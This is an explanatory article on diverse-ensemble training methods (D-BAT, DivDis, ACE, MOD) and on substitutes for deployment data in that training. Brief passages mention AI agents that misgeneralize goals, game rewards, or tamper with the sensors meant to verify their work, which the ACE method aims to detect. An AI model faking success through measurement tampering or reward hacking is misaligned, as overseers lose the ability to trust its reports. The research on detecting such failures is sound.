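# Generated and perturbed inputs as substitutes for deployment data in diverse-ensemble training

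## Why does disagreement training need extra inputs?

Disagreement training is a way to build machine-learning classifiers when the training data, even if free of errors, support more than one labelling rule. Engineers train several models on the same labelled examples, push them to give different answers on an additional set of unlabelled inputs, and keep the model whose answers they want.

In a training set of coloured shapes, for example, every image with label 1 might show a red triangle and every image with label 0 a blue square. A model that uses only colour would get all the training labels right, and so would a model that uses only shape. More images of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, because both give the same answer on each of them. They would give different answers on a blue triangle, but the training set doesn't contain one.

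Suppose the designers want a model to classify inputs by shape. Shape is then the intended feature, the property they want the model to use. Colour is a shortcut feature if it predicts the training labels but may fail to predict the correct labels in deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar case in animals, where rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle colour differences were smelling the paint. When the two features agree on every training example, the correlation between them is complete. The missing blue triangle is a conflict input, because its colour points to one label and its shape to the other. A hypothesis is any labelling rule that fits the training data, and here there are at least two, one based on shape and one on colour.

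Real data come close to a complete correlation between shortcut and label more often than one might expect. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a chest X-ray collection in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to spot the drain and then do badly on untreated patients, who matter most. Most work on shortcuts gives extra weight to a few labelled examples that break the correlation, as Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. When the correlation is complete, there are no such examples to reweight. According to *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), training sets often lack these examples in practice, particularly in medical imaging, where developers pool scans from institutions with different acquisition protocols.

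### Why a second random seed does not help

When several features predict the label equally well, networks trained from different random starting weights can still consistently favour the same feature. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with images in which features including colour, shape and scale were equally predictive. The researchers trained three different kinds of neural network, ten times each from different random starting weights, and checked each network on images where the features conflicted. All three kinds favoured colour by a wide margin. Two followed colour so completely that their accuracy on the other features fell to 33.3%, which is chance for three classes. Scimeca and colleagues propose that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, far more implement a rule with a short description than a rule with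 a long one.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found the same preference in a harsher setting. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. In a synthetic dataset, the networks relied on a simple feature that predicted the label correctly 95% of the time rather than on complex features that always did.

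Most of this evidence comes from constructed images. According to Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, researchers build data with obvious features because the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Networks also do not always favour colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, and in new mazes the agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Still, networks of the same kind trained on the same dataset seem to mostly make the same choice across settings.

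In an ordinary ensemble, engineers train several models independently and change only the random seed. A new seed changes where training starts but not which rule is easiest to learn, so the models are likely to learn the same one. Once a model has brought its training error to zero by using colour, there is little pressure for it to use shape as well. Shah and colleagues found that such ensembles still ignored every complex feature. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 networks on coloured shapes whose features were completely correlated, and all 100 relied on colour.

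The obvious remedy is to reward the models for disagreeing, but this requires inputs beyond the training images. Each training image has one correct label that every model must produce, so any disagreement there is an error by at least one model. The models can disagree without making training errors only on inputs whose labels the training data don't determine. These extra inputs don't need to be labelled. In the standard version, they are target data, which are unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will be deployed.

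### The D-BAT loss

Two groups published methods of this kind in 2022. D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. They first train a model $h_1$ in the usual way and freeze it. They then train a second model $h_2$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D} L(h_2(x),y)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{\tilde x\in\mathcal D_{\text{ood}}} A_{\tilde x}(h_1,h_2)\Big).$$

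Here $\mathcal D$ is the labelled training set with $N$ examples, and $L$ is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when $h_2$ predicts the correct label $y$ for the input $x$. $\mathcal D_{\text{ood}}$ is the set of extra inputs $\tilde x$ (the subscript stands for "out of distribution"), and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much disagreement counts against accuracy. The term $A$ is the disagreement loss, the part that penalises the models for predicting alike. With two classes it reads

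$$A_{\tilde x}(h_1,h_2) = -\log\left(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\right),$$

where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to label 0 on the input $\tilde x$, and so on. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would name different labels if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Say $h_1$ gives label 1 a probability of 0.9. If $h_2$ does the same, the sum is 0.18 and the loss is about 1.7. If $h_2$ gives label 1 only 0.1, the sum rises to 0.82 and the loss drops to about 0.2. With more than two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues take the label that one model predicts and lump all the others together as its opposite.

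The loss rests on a worst-case argument. Assume that some rule is correct in both training and deployment. We don't know which rule it is, but it must be among those that fit the training data. The error of $h_1$ in deployment therefore cannot exceed its disagreement with whichever of those rules disagrees with it most. Training $h_2$ is an attempt to find that rule, but it may fall short. Ideally, training would maximise the number of inputs on which the two models predict different labels, but that number changes in jumps, so training has to use a smooth surrogate. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved for two related losses that optimising the surrogate can fail to maximise the real disagreement, and they note that D-BAT's loss has no formal guarantee either.

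The formula does not require $h_1$ to stay frozen, but Pagliardini and colleagues also trained both models at once and advise against it. Joint training was unstable, and in a two-dimensional test it produced two different models, both more complicated than necessary, so neither learned the simplest rule. That rule may be the right one, since designers sometimes do want the model to use colour. Sequential training keeps it as the first model. However, Daniels and colleagues observed that D-BAT does poorly when neither feature is clearly easier to learn than the other. The first model then tends to mix the two, and a second model trained to disagree with that mixture may not learn either feature.

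### The DivDis loss

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, for "diversify and disambiguate". It trains one network with several output heads, all at the same time. The heads share the layers that process the image, and each makes its own prediction. Lee and colleagues considered simply rewarding opposite answers and decided against it. A colour head and a second head that reverses its answer on every extra input disagree completely, yet both look only at colour. They ask for statistical independence instead, and minimise the mutual information between each pair of heads $i$ and $j$:

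$$\mathcal L_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\otimes p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $f_i$ on a target input. The joint distribution $p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)$ describes how often each pair of predictions occurs, and the product on the right is what that distribution would be if the two heads' predictions were independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal.

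If the extra inputs contain all four combinations of two colours and two shapes equally often, a colour head and a shape head produce each of the four answer pairs a quarter of the time. Their answers are independent, so the loss is zero. Two colour heads always give the same answer, and their loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. A colour head and its exact opposite have the same loss, so reversing every answer does not reduce it.

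A head could also escape by giving one and the same label to every target input while still fitting the training data, since a constant answer is independent of everything. A second term guards against this:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The label-balance term pulls a head's overall shares of labels towards a distribution $p(y)$ that the engineers choose, usually the shares in the training set. The full objective is the sum of the classification loss of all heads, the mutual-information terms weighted by $\lambda_1$, and the label-balance terms weighted by $\lambda_2$.

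Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information is the wrong measure. In their counterexample, every extra input is a conflict input. The colour rule and the shape rule are then exact opposites on the extra inputs, so the loss penalizes the pair that training is meant to find, and its minimum is a diagonal boundary that mixes both features. Their calculation and the one by Lee and colleagues are both correct, but they assume different extra inputs. D-BAT suits a set made up almost entirely of conflict inputs, while DivDis suits one where they make up about half. Daniels and colleagues later confirmed this by varying the share of conflict inputs, called the conflict rate.

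### Choosing among the models

Diversifying produces a colour model and a shape model, and the second stage chooses between them. Lee and colleagues rank the target inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. They use 16 labels by default. On images that join a digit to a photograph, a single label was enough, which makes sense, since one labelled input on which two clean rules disagree is enough to choose between them. On completely correlated versions of two photo benchmarks, DivDis with four target labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

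Labels on randomly chosen target inputs also work, though many are wasted on inputs where the heads agree. A person can also choose a head without new labels by looking at maps of the image regions each head relies on. More labels on training images would not help, because every head already gets those right, so the choice is harder when deployment data are missing.

The selection step cannot make up for a lack of diversity in the ensemble. Lee and colleagues tested this by training models on photographs of water birds and land birds in which the background always matched the bird. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two independently trained models with the selection step reached 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%.

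### The two-feature theorem

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a small idealised example, D-BAT must find the second feature. Let colour $C$, shape $S$ and label $Y$ each be 0 or 1. In half of the training data all three are 0, and in the other half all three are 1. The first model has learned colour, so it gives label 1 the probability $P_1(Y=1\mid c,s)=c$. The extra inputs are the two combinations of colour and shape missing from the training data, in equal parts.

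Consider the input with $c=1$ and $s=0$. The first model is certain of label 1, so one of the two products inside the agreement formula vanishes, and $-\log P_2(Y=0\mid 1,0)$ remains. On the input with $c=0$ and $s=1$ the same step leaves $-\log P_2(Y=1\mid 0,1)$. The average is

$$\tfrac12\big(-\log P_2(Y=0\mid 1,0)-\log P_2(Y=1\mid 0,1)\big),$$

and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the second model is certain of label 0 on the first input and of label 1 on the other. The training labels fix its answers everywhere else.

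| Colour $c$ | Shape $s$ | Where the input occurs | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | training, label 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | training, label 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | extra inputs | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | extra inputs | 0 | 1 |

The last column matches the shape column in every row, so the second model follows the shape rule. Nobody had to label any extra inputs or specify that shape mattered.

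The proof depends on the bottom two rows. If the extra inputs had only repeated the top two, the disagreement loss would have pushed the second model to contradict the first exactly where the training labels require them to agree, and no choice of $\alpha$ could have made it learn about shape. Pagliardini and colleagues state that the extra inputs must show the features in combinations that the training data lack. The idealised world also leaves out a problem that can arise with real images. If a model can easily tell the extra inputs from the training images, it can behave normally on the training images and reverse its answers on the extra inputs without learning a new feature.

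The D-BAT experiments show that the method can work well but depends on the extra inputs. An ordinary model trained on handwritten digits whose colour always matched the digit scored 12.3% once the colours were random, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The better of two D-BAT models scored 90.2% with target data as the extra inputs. On the digit-and-photograph images, where guessing gives 50%, D-BAT reached 73.3% with target data, but only 58.0% when the photographs in the extra inputs showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks.

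### When there are no target data

Target data can be expensive to collect. Lee and colleagues had 600,030 unlabelled tissue images in addition to 455,954 labelled ones for a tumour-detection benchmark, but few projects can count on having that many. A hospital may hold such images but be unable to share them for privacy reasons. With a broad dataset, it may not be clear what to collect. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) argue that this is true of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs of everyday things, because it is unclear how to define, let alone obtain, images in which features and labels go together in a clearly different way.

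Sometimes the deployment setting does not exist yet, which is the case that matters most for AI safety. In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training, then competently pursues it elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The coin and its location were completely correlated in training, so a level with a moved coin is a conflict input, which the researchers could build because they knew what to move.

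*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent whose training labels are always correct. The agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training and differ only later, on adversarial code. Accurate data therefore do not prevent an agent from learning the wrong policy, and the experiments in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) induced this kind of failure with training examples that were all factually and logically correct. A developer who wants to rule it out before release cannot gather inputs from a situation that has not yet arisen.

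Researchers have therefore generated, perturbed or reused other inputs for the models to disagree on in place of target data. The simplest are random samples and augmented training images, which are copies altered by operations such as cropping. Rubinstein and colleagues reuse hard training examples, those on which the ensemble still has a high loss. Adversarial search changes an existing input in small steps towards a point where two models disagree. Scimeca and colleagues (2023) train a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and use its output as diffusion counterfactuals, images meant to combine features in a way the training data never did.

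## What must a substitute input contain?

Substitute inputs can help only if some of them are conflict inputs. Lee and colleagues build this requirement into their formal statement of the problem, which treats two functions as the same hypothesis if both fit the training data and give the same label to every extra input. If the extra inputs are a thousand more red triangles and blue squares, the colour rule and the shape rule count as one hypothesis. Adding a single blue triangle, which the two rules label differently, makes them separate hypotheses. But one image in a thousand contributes very little to the loss, so the proportion of conflict inputs also matters.

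Papers report the conflict rate in different ways. Daniels and colleagues call it the mix rate. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses its complement, the spurious ratio, which is the share of inputs on which the shortcut gives the correct label. A spurious ratio of 0.25 is a conflict rate of 0.75. The "mix ratio" in the DivDis paper is a different quantity that describes how far the labelled training data depart from a complete correlation.

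### How the conflict rate changes the two losses

Take a set of extra images in which both colours and both shapes are equally common. The first model is certain of the colour rule, and the second follows shape with 99% confidence. On a conflict input the two models name different labels with probability 0.99, so the D-BAT loss is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01. On an input where colour and shape agree, that probability is only 0.01 and the loss is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.61. At a conflict rate of $r$ the average is

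$$r\cdot 0.01+(1-r)\cdot 4.61.$$

A second model that copied the colour rule with the same confidence would have a loss of 4.61 on every input.

The mutual information in the DivDis loss behaves differently. If each model outputs a definite label, and each label makes up half of its answers, the mutual information depends only on how often the two models differ:

$$I(r)=1+r\log_2 r+(1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

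This is in bits, and one bit is the 0.69 nats that two colour heads share.

| Conflict rate | D-BAT loss, shape model (nats) | D-BAT loss, colour copy (nats) | Mutual information, shape model (bits) | Mutual information, colour copy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.15 | 4.61 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 4.61 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 | 1 |

(With 99% confidence in place of definite labels, the shape model's mutual information at the last three rates would be about 0.51, 0 and 0.92 bits.)

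Without conflict inputs, the shape model and the copy of the colour rule have the same D-BAT loss and the same mutual information, which DivDis uses as its loss. As the rate of conflict inputs rises, the shape model's D-BAT loss falls steadily. Its mutual information falls to zero at a rate of 0.5, then rises back to one bit at a rate of 1, where its DivDis loss again equals that of the colour copy. Pagliardini and colleagues raised the case in the last row as a counterexample to using mutual information.

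In the D-BAT columns, the shape model has a lower loss than the colour copy at every conflict rate above zero. This does not show that every such rate is enough, because a model that reverses the colour rule on all extra inputs has a loss of 0.01 at every rate. When every extra input is a conflict input, this model makes the same predictions on them as the shape model. When half of the extra inputs look just like training images, reversing the colour rule contradicts the training labels, and the outcome depends on the weight $\alpha$ of the disagreement loss.

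A short calculation shows how. Assume there are as many extra inputs as training examples, and that the model cannot tell the non-conflicting ones from training images. Let $q$ be the probability that the second model gives to the correct label on such an image. Training then minimises

$$-\ln q-\alpha(1-r)\ln(1-q),$$

and the minimum lies at $q=1/(1+\alpha(1-r))$. With $\alpha=1$ and a conflict rate of 0.5, the model's confidence in the correct label drops to two thirds. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 2 it drops below one half, and the model gets its own training images wrong.

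Pagliardini and colleagues warn that too much disagreement could force the second model into errors when the extra inputs resemble the training data. They used disagreement weights between 1 and one millionth, and preferred smaller ones for such inputs. A small weight helps the second model keep fitting the training labels, but it also weakens the pressure to find a new feature.

### Each loss has its own best rate

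Benoit and colleagues analysed the two losses in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Their inputs are points in a square. The correct label depends on whether a point is left or right of the centre, and the shortcut on whether it is above or below. The training data come only from the upper left and lower right quarters, where the two rules agree, so the conflict inputs lie in the other two quarters. Each model's decision boundary is a straight line through the centre, and the first model has already learned the shortcut, so its boundary is horizontal. To compare the losses alone, the researchers also trained DivDis one model at a time, as D-BAT does.

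Their Proposition 1 gives the second model at two conflict rates. At a rate of 1, D-BAT finds the correct vertical line, while sequential DivDis finds a diagonal. At a rate of 0.5, DivDis finds the vertical line, while D-BAT learns the reversed shortcut, which is wrong on every training point.

The DivDis result follows from what independence requires. Two balanced models are independent when they agree on exactly half of the extra inputs. If all of these are conflict inputs, the correct rule agrees with the shortcut on none of them, so the line has to tilt until it cuts the two conflict quarters in half. Between the two rates its angle to the horizontal is

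$$90^\circ-\arctan\frac{2r-1}{r},$$

where $r$ is the conflict rate. That gives 45° at a rate of 1, about 56° at 0.75 and 90° at 0.5. The 45° line classifies three quarters of the whole square correctly, against half for the shortcut, so DivDis still gains something at the wrong rate.

The proof for D-BAT assumes that both models are completely certain. If they agree on even one extra input, the disagreement loss is infinite, so Benoit and colleagues conclude that the second model must reverse the shortcut for any $\alpha$. This step is loose, since the usual classification loss is also infinite for a model that is certain and wrong. With less certain models, they say, the reversal occurs when $\alpha$ is large enough, which fits the calculation above. They trained linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 extra points, and the decision boundaries turned as the proposition predicts. The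 same rates were best for a small neural network. They offer no proof for the original DivDis, which trains its heads together, but in their experiments it recovered both rules at a rate of 0.5 and missed the correct one at a rate of 1.

The same pattern appeared in images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Benoit and colleagues varied the share of extra inputs in which the digit conflicted with the vehicle, then scored the better of the models on new images with random digits. D-BAT did best when every extra input was a conflict input, and both versions of DivDis did best when half were. At other shares, a method's accuracy was up to 30 percentage points below its best. As the share fell from half towards zero, the accuracy of all the methods fell towards chance. Images that join a digit to a piece of clothing gave similar results.

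The exact rate mattered much less on photographs of celebrities, where the models had to predict hair colour and could use gender as a shortcut. At conflict rates of 1, 0.5 and 0, D-BAT scored 84.6%, 82.8% and 74.6%, and sequential DivDis scored 84.8%, 86.1% and 73.2%. Including conflict inputs raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points, while changing the rate from 0.5 to 1 made a difference of less than two points. The two methods tied at a rate of 1, where D-BAT should have had the advantage. These are average accuracies, which may hide larger differences in the rarest combinations of hair colour and gender. Each method does seem to have a best rate, but missing it seems to lower accuracy far more on some data than on others.

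Tuning the disagreement weight did not remove the problem. Benoit and colleagues chose the best weight separately for each conflict rate on the digit-and-vehicle images, using a labelled validation set with random digits, but each method still did best at the same conflict rate as before. This was a generous test, because a developer without deployment data would have no such validation set.

Training more models did not help either, although a larger ensemble might be expected to include the intended rule eventually. On the digit-and-vehicle images, extra models did not make up for a badly chosen rate. The researchers also tried up to five models on the water-bird photographs to see whether a larger ensemble could make up for a less suitable pretrained network. D-BAT's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background was 57.1% with both two and five models. DivDis's accuracy varied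 between 48.4% and 51.7% with no clear trend, and its performance dropped when the number of heads was increased to as many as 64.

### Many different models can all be wrong

A larger ensemble is not guaranteed to contain an accurate model. Let $N$ be the number of inputs on which the models must differ. In Proposition 2 of the same paper, Benoit and colleagues show that there can be $2N-1$ models that all fit the training data, where any two agree on at most half of the $N$ inputs and none labels more than half of them correctly. This ensemble would be useless, even though it would count as very diverse under either disagreement loss.

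A case with four inputs makes this concrete. Say the correct labels are 0, 1, 1, 0. Consider seven models that label the four inputs as follows:

| Model | Labels given | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| C | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| D | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| E | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| F | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| G | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Any two rows match in two places or in none. The seven rows and the correct labels together form a Hadamard code, a set of strings in which any two differ in at least half their positions. Such codes exist for every length that is a power of two. To make the code fit a given task, Benoit and colleagues flip the same positions in every string so that one string equals the correct labels. This doesn't change where any two strings differ, so each remaining string is still right at most half the time.

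The proposition only establishes that such an ensemble exists. It relies on models that can assign any labels to new inputs, but networks are much more likely to learn some rules than others. Benoit and colleagues tested how far this holds for models trained to disagree. They took a model's labels, trained two new networks on them from different random starts, and measured how often the two networks agreed on new images. Agreement was 0.63 for random labels on photographs of everyday objects and 0.83 for the correct labels. It was 0.82 for labels from D-BAT models and 0.81 for labels from DivDis models, so these models had learned orderly rules of the kind networks tend to learn. Yet the D-BAT and DivDis models were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate, where guessing gives 50%.

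Half of the extra inputs in that experiment were conflict inputs, the rate that suits DivDis, but DivDis still did badly. Conflict inputs are therefore necessary but not sufficient. They prevent the second model from learning the same shortcut, but what it learns instead depends on which other rules are easy for the network to learn. Daniels and colleagues report a similar limitation: models can learn to disagree using unrelated features as long as they still do well on the labelled data.

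### Disagreeing only where conflict is likely

If few of the extra inputs are conflict inputs, it might be better to train the heads to disagree only on those. Daniels and colleagues designed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) to do this. The engineers first set a lower bound on the conflict rate. Two heads choosing between two labels can disagree in two ways, with the first answering 0 and the second 1, or the reverse. For each of these, ACE multiplies the two heads' probabilities for those answers on every extra input. It keeps only the inputs with the highest products, as many as the bound allows, and trains both heads to give the disagreeing answers with more confidence. The other extra inputs don't contribute to the loss.

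In a batch of 64 images, the algorithm selects three images for each way of disagreeing when the bound is 0.1, and sixteen when it is 0.5. It selects new images for every batch, and the bound starts at zero and rises during training. Small differences between the heads therefore grow on the images where they first appeared. When one way of disagreeing is much more common than the other, a variant of the method ranks all the candidates in a single list.

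In the coloured-shapes example, ACE would not penalise the shape model for agreeing with the colour model on red triangles if the bound is low enough to exclude them from the selection. If the bound is 0.5 and the real conflict rate is 0.1, at least four in five of the selected images are not conflict inputs, and ACE has the same problem as D-BAT.

Daniels and colleagues prove when the correct pair of rules reaches the lowest possible value of each loss. For D-BAT this happens only at a conflict rate of 1. For ACE it happens whenever each kind of conflict is at least as common as its bound. For DivDis it happens at a single rate,

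$$r^*=p(1-q)+(1-p)q,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of label 1 under the two rules. This equals 0.5 when labels are balanced but can be quite different when they are not. In the celebrity photographs one kind of conflict was about fifty times as common as the other, and the two features became independent at a conflict rate of about 0.75. So a designer who makes exactly half of the substitute inputs conflict inputs may still miss the rate that suits DivDis.

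These proofs show less than they may seem to. Wrong pairs of rules can also reach the lowest value, and as Daniels and colleagues note, ordinary training without any disagreement loss passes the test too.

One comparison of ACE, DivDis and D-BAT used six datasets, each with two completely correlated features. The datasets were points in a plane, two kinds of joined digit images, water birds, celebrity faces, and pairs of sentences in which a negation word signalled that one contradicted the other. For each dataset, the extra inputs had conflict rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three random seeds per setting. The score was the gain over ordinary training in accuracy on both features, because the aim was to recover both the shortcut rule and the intended one.

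With a bound of 0.1, ACE beat every other method at a conflict rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it was the best method at rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at a rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the theory predicts. But D-BAT's median score was low at every rate, probably because several of the datasets had no clearly simpler feature.

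The proof gives no reason to expect the cautious version's decline at high conflict rates, since a bound of 0.1 is still valid when the true rate is 1. A plausible explanation is that the method then uses only a tenth of the available images, and many wrong pairs of rules can satisfy so few. ACE thus replaces a fixed assumption about the conflict rate with one that engineers can set, but they still have to set it fairly well. Daniels and colleagues propose doing this without labels, by watching the validation loss.

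Low conflict rates matter because in many applications the two features will rarely disagree. One example in the ACE paper is measurement tampering, in which an AI agent interferes with the sensors that are supposed to show whether it did its job. The shortcut is to trust the sensors, and the conflict inputs, roughly 10% of the untrusted data, are cases where the sensors look fine but the outcome is bad. Only this kind of conflict can occur there, so Daniels and colleagues used only the half of the loss that covers it. On two benchmarks, ACE separated real successes from faked ones better than DivDis did. On one of them, it came within one point of the best specialised method, which, unlike ACE, used the fact that each case has several separate measurements.

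### What imperfect inputs cost

All of these experiments control the conflict rate and keep everything else about the extra inputs realistic. Substitute inputs will usually differ from deployment data in other ways too. Pagliardini and colleagues provide some evidence on how much these differences hurt, because they ran D-BAT both with target data and with real images from elsewhere. They replaced the cars and trucks in the digit-and-vehicle images with frogs and cats, and the coats and dresses in the digit-and-clothing images with other items. For tumour detection, they used unlabelled tissue images from a different hospital.

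| Test images | Ordinary training | D-BAT, target data | D-BAT, off-target data | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and vehicle (MNIST/CIFAR) | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% | 34% |
| Digit and clothing (MNIST/Fashion) | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% | 86% |
| Tissue (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% | 66% |

Off-target inputs helped in all three cases, but scores were 4.3 to 15.3 points lower than with target data. The two sets of joined images are a useful comparison because the researchers built them the same way. The drop was larger for cars and trucks, which the scores with target data suggest are harder for a small network to tell apart than coats and dresses.

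A zero joined to a frog is not strictly a conflict input, since a frog is neither a car nor a truck and the intended rule doesn't apply to it, but it can still be useful. The first model answers 0 based on the digit, so training pushes the second to answer 1, which it cannot do by using the digit in the same way. The second model could rely on the photograph throughout, as the designers hope. Or it could follow the digit when the photograph shows a vehicle and reverse the digit when it shows anything else. Both strategies satisfy the loss, but only the first requires the model to distinguish cars from trucks. Generated images carry the same risk if an artefact lets the model recognise them as generated.

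A fourth pair of results, on coloured digits, is weak evidence about how much off-target data reduce accuracy, because the two scores come from different tasks. D-BAT scored 90.2% with target data and 90.1% with off-target data. To obtain off-target inputs, Pagliardini and colleagues removed the digits 5 to 9 from the training and test sets and used them, in random colours, as the extra inputs. This made the task easier, since the models had to distinguish five digits instead of ten, and the score of ordinary training rose from 12.3% to 27.1%. On a set of household objects in different visual styles, D-BAT made almost no difference to a single model with either kind of extra input, so that comparison doesn't show the effect of off-target data either.

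The target data in these experiments were not ideal for D-BAT, which works best when all the extra inputs are conflict inputs. In the joined images the digit was random, so only about half of them were. D-BAT still reached 94.8% on digits and clothing, which shows that it can work despite an unfavourable conflict rate when the intended feature is easy to learn. Pagliardini and colleagues also used labelled validation images to decide which of the two models to report, and for the joined images these had random digits, as in the test set. The off-target column therefore shows what D-BAT can do when the disagreement loss uses no target data but labelled data that break the correlation are still available for choosing the model.

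## Can random, augmented or hard training samples stand in?

Off-target photographs preserved part of D-BAT's gain, but somebody still had to collect them. A computer can produce random inputs for almost nothing. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, train networks to spread their predictions over inputs drawn from the whole input space. Their method, MOD, minimises

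$$L_{\text{in}}-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\big[\sigma^2_{\text{mod}}(x)\big].$$

$L_{\text{in}}$ is the average training loss of the networks, and $\sigma^2_{\text{mod}}(x)$ is the variance of their predictions on the input $x$. Because the variance term has a minus sign, training favors higher variance on inputs from the distribution $Q$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term. Jain and colleagues advise using the largest $\gamma$ that does not worsen the loss on held-out data from the training distribution, so choosing $\gamma$ requires no deployment data.

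They use the uniform distribution for $Q$ because nobody knows what deployment will bring. With $N$ possible inputs, the worst deployment setting for any $Q$ always presents the input to which $Q$ gives the lowest probability. Under a uniform $Q$ that probability is $1/N$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $Q$ to the deployment distribution is $\log N$. Any other $Q$ gives some input a probability below $1/N$, so its worst-case divergence is larger. This argument covers only the worst case, and a typical random input may still be useless.

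The MOD-R variant gives more weight to variance on random inputs that are farther from their five nearest training examples in the current batch. MOD-in rewards variance on the training examples, and MOD-Adv moves the random inputs by a step of adversarial search before rewarding variance on them.

Jain and colleagues tested the methods on regression tasks: 38 datasets on how strongly a protein binds to short DNA sequences, nine standard tabular datasets, and photographs labelled with a person's age. From each dataset they held back an unusual group for testing, such as the oldest tenth of the people photographed. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, which penalize confident errors. Lower scores are better.

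| Held-back test group | Ordinary ensemble | MOD | MOD-R | MOD-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA with the strongest binding | 0.749 | 0.715 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| DNA made up mostly of the bases G and C | −0.694 | −0.701 | −0.696 | −0.695 |
| Photographs of the oldest people | 1.310 | 1.129 | 1.185 | 1.263 |

MOD beat the ordinary ensemble on six of the nine tabular datasets. On the photographs, the typical error of the age predictions fell only slightly (0.388 to 0.375 on a rescaled age), so most of the gain seems to come from less confident predictions. The aim throughout was to improve uncertainty estimates, and none of the tasks had a known shortcut. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) later applied a diversity term on outside samples to classification, again mainly to improve uncertainty estimates.

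Whether random inputs could separate colour from shape depends on how the data represent these two features. If an input is two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, uniform sampling produces all four combinations equally often, which is a conflict rate of 0.5. The DNA task is similar because there are only about 32,000 distinct sequences of eight bases, and every one is a real molecule.

Images are different, because a random 32-by-32-pixel image contains neither a triangle nor a square, and its average colour is almost always the same grey (the average of each colour channel typically differs from the midpoint by about 0.9% of the channel's range). Neither the colour rule nor the shape rule gives such an image a label. Two models can therefore respond differently to noise and both still use colour on real images.

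### What an augmentation can separate

Augmented training images are more realistic than noise, but most augmentations leave the correlation intact. An augmentation creates a conflict input only if it changes one feature enough to point to the other label and leaves the other feature alone. Here is what common operations do to a red triangle when the other class is blue squares:

| Operation | Colour afterwards | Shape afterwards | Conflict input? |
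|---|---|---|---|
| Crop or shift | red | triangle | no |
| Blur or added noise | red | triangle, less distinct | no |
| Random change of hue | any | triangle | sometimes |
| Shuffling patches of the image | red | none | no, the shape rule has no answer |
| Blending with a blue square | part red, part blue | part triangle, part square | no, both features shift together |

The table would look different for other features. For example, if position is the shortcut, cropping an image can separate an object from its position. Pasting half of one image onto another creates a conflict input if the cut runs between the two features, as it could in the joined digit-and-vehicle images.

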